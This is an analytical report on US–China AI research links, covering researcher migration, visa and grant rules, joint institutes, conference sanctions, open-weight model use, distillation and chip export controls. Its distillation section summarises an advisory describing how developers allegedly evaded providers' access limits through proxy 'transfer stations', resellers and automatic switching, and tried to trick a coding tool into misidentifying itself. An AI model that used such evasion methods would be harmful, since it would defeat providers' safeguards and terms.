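The most recent evidence on researchers' movement comes from data on NeurIPS authors. Researchers usually use the country of an author's first degree as a stand-in for origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the 2019 figures below, and *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) gives those for 2022 and 2025. The 2025 sample has more than 10,000 authors, compared with 675 in 2019.

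| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based in the US | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Based in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Of those with a first degree from China, based in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The number of Chinese-trained researchers abroad has almost certainly risen, although the last row looks like the end of Chinese migration. In 2019, 63% of authors with Chinese first degrees were outside China, and they made up about 18% of all authors at the conference. In 2025 only 31% were outside China, but they again made up about 18% of all authors, because a much larger share of authors had Chinese first degrees. The conference itself has expanded a great deal, so that 18% now represents more people.

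The US in particular has come to rely more on these researchers. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Carnegie Endowment found that the share had risen a further four percentage points by 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that seven of the 11 founding researchers at Meta's Superintelligence Lab, set up that year, were born in China.

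Like counts of papers, the table misses many researchers in American company laboratories, so it probably exaggerates how far the US has fallen behind.

Ma and Yang also calculated that for every researcher with an American first degree working in China in 2025, 30 with Chinese first degrees worked in the US, down from 46 in 2022. They call this largely a one-way flow, whereas AlShebli and colleagues found substantial movement both ways. The two results are compatible because the studies count returnees differently. AlShebli and colleagues count someone who studies in Beijing, takes a doctorate in Pittsburgh and goes home as a mover to China, while Ma and Yang count that person as a Chinese researcher working in China.

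Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from Chinese universities and worked at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three had gone to other countries. Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the US for a doctorate stayed long term. The sample is too small for the difference between 87% and 90% to show a change.

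News reports give a different impression. Liu's *The returnees* (2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers returning to China, and the South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) lists prominent departures in several fields. Both can be accurate about the people they describe, but a list of departures can't show how many stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, however, includes only people who were already established in 2019, and younger researchers may behave differently.

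However, the ten who left were influential. Five became professors at top Chinese universities, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and two founded start-ups. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in 2023.

The larger change is among researchers who never leave China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reported that about three-fifths of the researchers with Chinese first degrees continued their studies in China. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a study from Stanford and the Hoover Institution which found that some of the people building China's frontier models had never trained, worked or published abroad, which means they have no former American colleagues to write papers with.

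### Visas and travel

Ma and Yang suggest that more Chinese researchers stay in China because jobs in its AI industry are easier to find and American visas are harder to get. They point in particular to a 2020 proclamation, from Trump's first term, that suspended entry for certain Chinese graduate students and researchers. It applies to people with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology between civilian and military organisations. In November 2026 Ma called for the proclamation's repeal, 凤凰网 reported.

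The figures don't show how much each reason contributed. The share of Chinese-trained researchers who stayed in China rose by 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, when the pandemic also closed borders, and by another 12 points by 2025, after China reopened. Visa rules may explain some of the later rise, but by then graduates could also join companies such as DeepSeek or Moonshot without leaving the country.

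Rules can also discourage people they don't formally exclude. Sheehan and Zhuang write that from 2018, Chinese students faced long delays renewing visas and could not be sure of finishing their degrees. Some engineers reported that American customs officers had searched their phones and laptops. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Prosecutions of Chinese scientists, many of which later collapsed, added to the fear. Even routine visits became harder to arrange, since daily flights between the two countries were still below 30% of their pre-pandemic number in late 2025.

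The Trump administration has since made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China, by contrast, is trying to attract them with a new visa for scientists and generous research grants, though judging by the headline, few have come.

Beijing has been more restrictive with its own AI experts. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the US. Officials feared that the travellers would reveal confidential work, or that the US would detain them and use them as leverage in negotiations. The guidance was not a formal ban, but researchers at Chinese companies have good reason to follow it. It affects the people whose contacts would be most useful to American laboratories and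 intelligence services.

### What fewer movers would do to joint research

If fewer researchers moved between the two countries, the number of joint papers would fall only slowly. Figures from AlShebli and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how slowly for researchers who return from the US to China. Suppose the same number return every year and each publishes at a steady rate for 20 years. Suppose also that the share of their papers with American co-authors falls evenly from 57% to 36% over the first ten years and then stays there. If the number returning each year suddenly halved, their joint papers would fall by about 3% in the first year, 16% after five years, 28% after ten and 50% after 20.

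The delay is even longer when students stop moving. Someone who gave up on an American doctorate in 2020, because of the proclamation or the pandemic, would have graduated around 2025. The joint papers they would have written as a young professor in China would only now be starting to appear. Counts of joint papers up to 2025 are therefore weak evidence about the effect of the visa rules.

A wave of researchers returning to China could hide the decline, because researchers write most with their American colleagues just after they leave the US. The number of joint papers would stay high for several years, even if fewer students were going to the US and fewer future partners were being trained there.

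The calculation assumes that a researcher who never moves writes hardly any joint papers. It probably exaggerates the loss, because some would find American partners anyway, at conferences or through a former classmate. Researchers who move also bring more than joint papers. Li, a researcher at the RSIS school of international studies in Singapore, told the broadcaster CNA for *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning the practical knowledge people pick up by working side by side. Elite researchers and founders may still be able to cross the border, but students and mid-career engineers will find it harder.

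The Chinese-trained researchers already in the US should slow the decline, since those who moved there kept writing papers with colleagues in China as often as before. But many have changed employers. Of the 87 in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who stayed in the US, 41 now work for American companies. Such companies often treat their methods as trade secrets, so an engineer who wrote papers with friends at Tsinghua while at a university may no longer be free to do so.

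## The institutions that host joint research and the rules they work under

Two researchers who trust each other can start a joint paper by email, but a project that needs more than a laptop usually needs their employers' support. A university or company pays the researchers and doctoral students and provides data and computers. Its lawyers check the export rules, its ethics board approves work on patients, and it has to answer for the project if the government objects.

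When an institution withdraws from joint research, access to a hospital's data can end the same day, and a doctoral student may need a new supervisor within months. Joint papers keep appearing for a year or two because the work behind them is already done. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* therefore treats counts of joint papers as a lagging indicator.

### The government agreement and shared grants

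US President Jimmy Carter and Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the Science and Technology Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) describes it as part of a US strategy to build ties with China against the Soviet Union. The agreement gave government agencies a basis for joint projects. It also encouraged universities and laboratories to start their own, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*.

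The two governments usually renewed their science and technology agreement every five years. In August 2023 and again in February 2024, they extended it by only six months, the South China Morning Post reported. They signed a new five-year version on 13 December 2024, after more than three months with no agreement in force. VOA reported that the new version took effect retroactively from August. University projects could continue during the gap because they had never needed permission under the agreement.

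The new text is much narrower. A State Department official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) described it as limited to basic research between government bodies, and gave earthquake sensor data as an example. ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China* also reported that it does not support work on "critical and emerging technologies", and the US government's list of those technologies includes AI. The agreement therefore no longer supports joint AI research, though it doesn't forbid it.

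China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a commentary on Chinese intellectual-property law, identifies other gaps. The agreement does not protect private companies, and the governments will not exchange information on patents that result from joint work. Ownership has long been contentious. The old agreement called for a fair division of inventions, but a Chinese regulation in force until 2019, which ranked above the agreement in Chinese law, gave the Chinese side ownership of improvements made in China. China changed the regulation after the US brought a case at the World Trade Organization, but China IPR argues that a loose Chinese translation of the new agreement could let officials bring the old terms back through lower-level rules. This would affect companies seeking patents much more than professors who publish all their work.

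The Quincy Institute is more hopeful, citing new terms on reciprocity, data security and dispute resolution. It proposes using them as the basis for a wider system of cooperation with safeguards. Including AI would require a new negotiation because the current terms cover government projects in other fields.

Shared grants have also funded little AI research. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and its Chinese counterpart, the National Natural Science Foundation of China, have run joint programmes in which each paid the researchers in its own country. These mainly covered environmental and biological subjects, such as biodiversity and the supply of food, energy and water. NSF closed its Beijing office in 2018. AI researchers have mostly combined separate grants, one from each country. Neither government planned these projects, and a change in either funder's conditions can stop them.

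### Joint institutes and company laboratories

Some American universities set up joint institutes with Chinese partners. Georgia Tech and Tianjin University had one in Shenzhen, as did UC Berkeley and Tsinghua University, and the University of Michigan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University had one in Shanghai. These institutes taught engineering students, many of whom went on to American graduate schools, and gave professors a laboratory and a legal base in both countries.

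All three partnerships ended within about half a year. Georgia Tech announced its withdrawal in September 2024, nearly four years after the Commerce Department put Tianjin University on a trade blacklist. Later that month, a US House committee published a report attacking such institutes, and Berkeley said it was giving up its share of the one in Shenzhen. Michigan ended its partnership in January 2025, after pressure from the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar. Larger joint campuses, including Duke Kunshan University and NYU Shanghai, outlasted these closures.

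When a partnership ends, the laboratory normally stays open. The Chinese university keeps the building, most of the staff and the students, and the American university loses access to them. The students lose the easiest route to an American doctorate.

Staff at Microsoft Research Asia, which opened in Beijing in 1998, can work with colleagues near Seattle without a contract with a foreign university, because they all have the same employer. American export controls still apply when a company sends restricted technology to its own employees in China.

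Other American companies have scaled back their research in China. IBM closed its research and development operations there in 2024, and Amazon closed its Shanghai AI laboratory in July 2025. Microsoft kept its Beijing laboratory but restricted it. In January 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft's leaders had debated the laboratory's future, and that researchers there could not work on sensitive subjects such as facial recognition and quantum computing. Microsoft had also opened an outpost in Vancouver, where staff could use technology unavailable to them in Beijing. A laboratory can therefore stay open and keep publishing while its access to the company's most advanced work shrinks.

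### Conferences

Conferences have their own rules about who may take part. A US non-profit foundation runs NeurIPS, so American sanctions law applies to it even when the conference meets in Sydney. The dispute of March 2026 arose from confusion between the Treasury's SDN list, which names people and organisations with whom Americans may do almost no business, and a broader database that combines many lists. The Wire China reported that the database includes dozens of Chinese entities, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

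NeurIPS first pointed authors to the broader set. *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, in The Transmitter, describes uncertainty over whether researchers at listed institutions could still submit, review or edit papers. Baptista reported that NeurIPS withdrew the rules, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said that only the SDN list applied. The correction was not very clear. In April, the "Institutional Eligibility" section of the NeurIPS (2026) handbook was a single line sending readers to State Department guidelines, although the Treasury keeps the SDN list.

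By then Chinese researchers had begun to withdraw. Two from Tencent had turned down senior roles at the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology accused the organisers of politicising academic exchange (Tang, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, 2026). It also moved its travel funding to Chinese conferences and to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. Many NeurIPS authors work in China, so a full boycott would have deprived the conference of many papers and reviewers.

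The episode resembles one from 2019, when the engineering association IEEE barred employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers and lifted the ban within days. In both cases an American organisation read the law more strictly than it had to and backed down after Chinese protests. A conference can correct a mistake like this quickly, but it is harder to persuade people to come back once they have sent their paper elsewhere or lost their travel money.

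### What a US university must do

American universities have to disclose foreign ties, check their partners against government lists and meet each funder's conditions. Since 2 December 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF 2025) has required new certifications with each proposal, including one that every senior researcher has completed research security training. Researchers must also declare their foreign posts and sources of support. NSF's *Important Notice* requires universities that receive NSF money to report each year any financial support of $50,000 or more from China and other "countries of concern".

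The lists are harder to follow. A guide from the University of California, San Francisco explains that Congress and the agencies created them under different laws, with different legal effects. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to the organisations on it. The Pentagon keeps the 1260H list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military and the 1286 list of foreign institutions it regards as a risk to defence research.

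None of these lists was designed to ban joint papers. 胡 (2026) makes this argument against NSF in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in China's official science newspaper, saying that the export rules exempt published basic research and that the 1260H list only keeps companies out of the military supply chain. That is broadly right, but a joint project usually involves more than its final paper. An American professor who sends a server or unpublished technical details to a university on the Entity List may need a licence, even if everyone intends to publish the results.

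Funders can, however, use the lists to set their own conditions, as the Pentagon already does. The defence act signed on 18 December 2025 (outlined in Crowell's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025) added a year to a limit on funding for basic research with institutions on the 1286 list. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) notes that the Pentagon can still grant waivers case by case.

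NSF announced a similar but stricter policy on 8 July 2026, in a letter titled *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. Senior researchers could not work with a listed organisation, or with any of its employees, on an NSF-funded project. They also could not hold a post at a listed organisation or take research support from one while the grant lasted. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that NSF had previously weighed each case. NSF now concluded that no safeguard would be enough. According to 胡, the foundation provides about a quarter of federal money for basic research at American universities.

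The ban is still a proposal. NSF's target date was 1 October, but it published a revised draft on 28 October, after receiving more than 3,000 comments. FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies, welcomed that the revised ban applies only to organisations on named lists and that researchers may still attend international conferences where people exchange information openly. On 4 December, McKenzie (2026) reported in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* that research organisations still expected the rules to complicate compliance and discourage useful projects.

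The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the terms of all federal grants, proposed a broader rule in May. The draft would extend limits on work with China to every federal assistance programme, according to Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026). *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that NSF had planned to align its guidance with the draft but dropped the idea in the autumn. Congress has blocked the OMB rule until 11 December, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*.

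| American rule | Effect on work with a Chinese partner | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSF certifications and reports | Researchers declare foreign ties, and universities report larger sums | In force |
| Entity List | Exports of goods and unpublished technology may need a licence | In force |
| Pentagon limit on basic research | No money for work with institutions on the 1286 list without a waiver | In force |
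| NSF ban | No NSF-funded work with listed organisations or their employees | Proposed |
| OMB rule | Limits on work with China in all federal grants | Blocked until 11 December |

The difference between the two proposals matters a great deal for AI. *Science* reported that the NSF ban would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to the opening reproduced in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. That seems overstated. *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规* (2026), an article from the Chinese medical website 丁香园, checked the lists and did not find Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang University on them as whole universities. These five do much of China's best academic work in AI. The NSF ban would do more damage to ties with companies such as Baidu, which is on the 1260H list.

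The OMB rule would make no such exceptions. 观察者网's *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), which summarises the Science report for Chinese readers, gives the example of Omar Yaghi, a Nobel laureate in chemistry whom Tsinghua recruited from Berkeley. Scientists with federal grants could still work with Yaghi under NSF's policy, but not under OMB's.

Neither proposal goes as far as the SAFE Research Act, which the House passed as part of its defence bill in 2025. According to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025), the act would have barred federal agencies from funding researchers who had collaborated with "foreign adversaries" in the previous five years. Taking part in a conference could have counted as collaboration. Congress dropped the measure that December, but a May 2026 bill in Congress revives the idea and would define collaboration to include visiting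 posts, shared supervision of students and anything else an agency head decides to add.

Two people can sign the same paper after doing separate parts of it, so it is unclear whether co-authorship alone counts as collaboration. Kevin Wozniak of COGR, an association of research universities, told Science that it does not necessarily, though the National Institutes of Health (NIH) treats co-authorship as one sign of improper collaboration.

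Universities will probably respond to such doubts by refusing collaborations. According to Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, a false certification could expose them to claims under the False Claims Act. That law allows the government to recover three times its losses. Because the university carries most of the legal risk of a joint paper while the professor gets most of the benefit, a cautious compliance office may turn down a partner whom the rules allow. The University of Kentucky told its researchers to have NSF collaborations screened months before any ban could take effect.

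### What a Chinese university must do

Chinese rules focus more on data than on partners. China has no equivalent of NSF's list of forbidden foreign universities and no single national permit covering every joint paper. Universities and hospitals approve their own projects. Since December 2023, international projects that need an ethics review, such as those involving people, have had to pass one in each partner's country. Work that touches on state secrets or restricted technology needs further approval, and officials have wide discretion over what counts as sensitive.

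China's data rules come mainly from two 2021 laws, on data security and personal information. The Cyberspace Administration relaxed the rules in March 2024. Data from academic cooperation can now leave the country freely if it contains no personal information and nothing the state classes as "important data". Medical records count as sensitive personal information, so an institution that sends abroad the records of fewer than 10,000 people in a year needs a standard contract with the recipient or a certificate. For 10,000 people or more, it needs a security assessment by the Administration, as it does for any "important data". Letting a foreign partner view the records over the internet counts as sending them abroad.

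The health authorities regulate genetic data under a separate system, and foreign partners need approval or registration for much of the work that uses it. The detailed 2023 rules exclude medical images, which is one reason imaging projects are easier to arrange than genetic ones.

Chinese policy also affects where researchers publish. In 2020 the science ministry told evaluators to judge scientists by a few representative papers, at least a third of which should normally appear in Chinese journals. If a foreign journal asks for the data behind a state-funded paper, the authors must first deposit that data with their own institution. These rules allow joint papers but reduce the career value of a foreign conference paper for a Chinese author. The China Association for Science and Technology has done the same more directly by deciding not to recognise NeurIPS papers.

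### One project under both sets of rules

The Quincy Institute describes a typical exchange as one in which Chinese hospitals contribute patients and data and American laboratories contribute computing skill. For example, a computer scientist at an American state university, with an NSF grant and a method for finding small tumours with little training data, might want to write a joint paper with a radiologist at a hospital attached to Fudan University who has chest scans from 30,000 patients.

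The American university first checks Fudan, the hospital and each Chinese co-author against the lists. Fudan passes, but a co-author with a second job at a listed laboratory would count as an employee of a restricted organisation under the planned ban. The professor then declares the partnership to NSF. If the hospital contributes $60,000, the university must include the money in its annual report. Export rules cause little trouble as long as the method and results are intended for publication and nobody ships restricted equipment.

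NIH funding would make the collaboration harder. In April 2025 NIH closed its controlled-access databases to institutions in China, so the radiologist could not use the American patient data in them. 丁香园, again drawing on Science, reports that NIH has told some grant holders to get approval before publishing any paper with an author at a foreign institution, even if all the work was done in the US.

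The number of patients also creates an obstacle on the Chinese side. A hospital that removes names but keeps an identifier linking each scan to a patient still holds personal information, so sending all 30,000 scans abroad would require a security assessment, which can take months. The simplest solution is to leave the scans in Shanghai. The American team sends its code, the hospital trains the model on its own computers, and only the overall accuracy figures go back. If the two teams later add the patients' gene sequences, they also need to deal with the health authorities. Finally, they choose where to publish, and the radiologist may prefer a medical journal to NeurIPS.

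If the partner were at Beihang University in Beijing instead, the project would most likely stop at the first step, the check against the lists, before anyone shared scans or code. Beihang does extensive defence research and has been on the Entity List since 2001. A Pentagon-funded project would need a waiver if Beihang is on the 1286 list. Today an NSF-funded team could still ask for its case to be considered, but the planned NSF ban would rule the project out. Without federal money, a paper based only on published methods could be legal, though many universities would refuse to take the risk. The lists do not show how far such projects have helped the Chinese military.

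The lists also include partners with less obvious military ties. 丁香园 reports that Sichuan University and Sun Yat-sen University are on them, and both are general universities with some of China's largest hospitals. A radiologist at one of these hospitals may have no connection to weapons research, but under the NSF ban, a joint paper on lung scans would still depend on whether a US compliance officer decided that the hospital was part of the university.

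## Models, chips and ideas that cross the border without joint projects

A great deal of AI knowledge moves between the US and China without joint projects, and American rules on those projects barely restrict it. If an American compliance office rejects a joint project with a radiologist at Sichuan University's hospital, the radiologist can still download the American team's published papers and code that evening, along with an American open-weight model to run on the hospital's computers. Nobody in the US has to approve this or even know about it.

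Some of these transfers are welcome, some are paid trade and some look more like theft, depending mainly on who has given permission.

| Route | What crosses the border | Who has agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research | Results, methods, data and practical know-how | Researchers and institutions in both countries |
| Free use | Published papers, code and model weights | The publisher, who has opened them to everyone |
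| Licensed trade | Chips, computing time and paid access to models | Buyer and seller, within government rules |
| Taking without permission | Stolen files, smuggled chips, answers collected against a company's terms | Only the side that gains |

### Where the lines fall

A Chinese laboratory can freely download Meta's Llama and adapt it to Chinese medical questions, without Meta's help and perhaps without its knowledge. However, Llama's licence sets conditions, including a ban on most military uses. A laboratory that ignored them would be using the model without permission, even though it had obtained the file legally.

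When an American start-up builds a product on Alibaba's Qwen and runs the model on its own machines, Alibaba receives no customer data and usually no fee. Alibaba still gains influence, because engineers get used to its models and write software that works with them.

Renting chips is harder to classify. A company from Hangzhou might rent time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that somebody else owns, so the chips never enter China. In guidance issued in May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. This requirement covered servers the Hangzhou company bought for itself in Malaysia, but it was much less clear that it covered servers the company only rented. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that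 controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Large rentals of this kind have needed a licence since November, so a contract that was ordinary trade a few months earlier could now be a violation.

A developer who pays for thousands of answers from Anthropic's Claude and trains a rival model on them breaks Anthropic's terms of use. That is normally a matter for a civil court, whereas stealing trade secrets is a crime. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recalls that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Training on another model's answers is allowed when its developer permits it, as DeepSeek does in the licence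 for R1.

### How much each side uses the other's open models

WIRED found 141 joint US–China papers in its analysis of the December 2025 NeurIPS conference. It also found that the American model Llama appeared in 106 papers with authors at Chinese institutions, and the Chinese model Qwen in 63 papers with authors at American ones. These add up to 169, more than the number of joint papers, although a joint paper that uses either model could be in both totals.

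These figures show that using the other country's models had become normal at a leading conference. Researchers need a model's weights to study its internals, and they can get them for Llama or Qwen but not for Claude or GPT, so the availability of weights often matters more to them than the developer's nationality. The figures don't show that Chinese researchers depend more on American models than American researchers do on Chinese ones, because the two groups of authors differ in size and the search covered only one family of models from each country. A model may also appear in a paper just because the authors tried their method on it.

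American companies have since taken up Chinese models as well. In January 2026, The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reported that the Qwen family had passed 700 million downloads. That figure is worldwide, and a single automated system can download the same model many times, so it is a poor measure of the number of American users. By July the evidence was more direct. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) described prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Nearly 200 American start-ups had also asked Washington not to cut off their access to such models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, published by China's Ministry of Commerce. The ministry has an interest in publicising that request, but the request fits what a software executive told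 Axios the same month about the price of closed models.

Most developers of open-weight models release the trained model but keep back the training data and many details of the method. A start-up can adapt Qwen to write legal contracts without learning how to train the next Qwen. Free use of these models therefore spreads AI abilities more easily than it spreads the skill of building frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

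### How distillation works

Distillation lets a developer transfer abilities from a model even when its weights stay private on the owner's servers. The developer needs a strong "teacher" model to answer questions and a weaker "student" model to train. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. The developer collects thousands of questions that call for the skill it wants, such as finding bugs in code.
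2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It throws out the bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the sums.
4. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers itself.

In the last step, the student goes through each saved answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and predicts what comes next. The training program calculates a penalty, called the loss:

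loss = − Σ log p(token *k* of the teacher's answer | the question and tokens 1 to *k* − 1)

Here p is the probability that the student assigned to the token the teacher produced. A token adds about 2.3 to the loss if the student assigned it a 10% chance, but only about 0.1 if the student assigned it 90%. The program adjusts the student's parameters to lower the total loss, and over many examples the student's answers become more like the teacher's.

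This works because the student isn't starting from nothing. It has already trained on an enormous amount of text and has met most of the facts and programming commands it needs. What it tends to lack is a reliable way of putting them together on a hard problem: which step to try first, when to check a result, when to give up and start again. A few thousand worked solutions show exactly that. Since the student has to fit all of them with the same parameters, it picks up habits that also work on questions the teacher never answered. (A chess player can likewise improve by studying a grandmaster's games without knowing how the grandmaster trained.)

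In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used the cheaper GPT-4o mini to translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a large Qwen model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes this project and larger ones. In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before using it to train smaller Qwen models.

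Training on an American model's answers appeals to developers short of chips because they can reuse the answer to an expensive query. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that an American model could answer a difficult question once, and a Chinese team could then keep the answer and train on it as often as it liked.

In distillation, the student model learns mainly the skills that the questions cover, and a small student lacks the capacity to reproduce everything a large teacher can do. The developer still needs chips to train the student and many more to serve it to customers. Closed services normally return only the text of an answer, and often just a summary of the reasoning. Anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher can also see the probability it assigns to every possible next token, which provides much more information per example. An open-weight model such as Qwen is therefore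 technically easier to distil than a closed one such as Claude.

The Shanghai researchers also warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation may stop innovating and have to wait for someone else's next breakthrough.

### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

American complaints about distillation grew through 2026. In a February memo, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using elaborate pipelines to extract the abilities of American models, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to a House committee in April. Anthropic made similar accusations. The White House also complained in April, and in July American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu.

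The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, when the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published an advisory on Chinese distillation. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into identifying itself as a MiniMax product.

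American companies restrict access from China, and the advisory also describes how the developers allegedly got around these limits. They sent requests through "transfer stations", grey-market services that hide a customer's location, and through resellers that strip out information about the user. Teams shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and if a provider blocked one path, software automatically switched to another. The agencies urge American companies to look for such patterns, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could do some harm to honest research, since a university team that sends thousands of test questions to a model looks rather like a distiller.

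The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. Their boldest claim, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, is that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. But the scale of a campaign reflects a company's effort and is only indirect evidence of what it gained. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens of American answers would be less than 0.1 per cent of that. Even so, a small amount of data can improve a model substantially at the end of training. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples from R1 to make Llama and Qwen models much better at reasoning.

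The advisory also contains some errors or unexplained details. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek drew on "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the original R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, in which case only the dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and use. None of this disproves the main accusation, but the list evidently mixes different kinds of use.

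China has disputed the accusations of distillation while also defending the practice, and the two defences are in tension. After the release of Kimi K3 in July, China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked any evidence and pointed to the very short interval between the releases of American and Chinese frontier models. In the same statement, it called distillation a common practice and accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

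A blanket denial is hard to believe when Chinese researchers describe in their own papers how they trained on OpenAI's answers, but those papers don't prove the secret campaigns in the advisory. The charge of a double standard is weak when applied to Chinese open-weight models, because a company that distils Qwen under its licence has Alibaba's permission. It is stronger when applied to training data in general, because American developers built their models partly on text whose writers never agreed to that use.

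The US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kimi K3's performance is consistent with the American view. It did very well at front-end coding, which American models will do for any paying customer, and much worse at breaking into networks, which the public versions of those models often refuse to help with. But Moonshot may have put more effort into coding, or had too little computing power to train well for both.

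Distillation alone can't explain how well Chinese models perform. Developers in dozens of other countries can buy the same answers from American models, and very few of them have a model close to Kimi, so using those answers well must also take skill and computing power. Distillation has probably saved Chinese companies months of work on particular capabilities. Measuring its share of Chinese progress would require training comparable models with and without the American data, and nobody has published such a comparison.

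### What the chip controls allow

Since October 2022, the US has concentrated its controls on computing power, which is harder to copy than a model's answers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest changes, describes the purpose as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need to develop and run frontier models, for military and civilian uses.

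The US still bans the sale of its best chips to China, but in January 2026 it eased the rules for the tier below. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a "presumption of denial", under which officials normally refuse a licence, to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its memory is slow enough and its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

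The seller must also show that American customers won't have to wait longer for their orders. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the US. An independent American laboratory has to test samples before the chips go to China, and the Chinese buyer has to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips over the internet. The easier treatment applied only to chips going to China itself, so a Chinese company that wanted H200s for a branch in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial.

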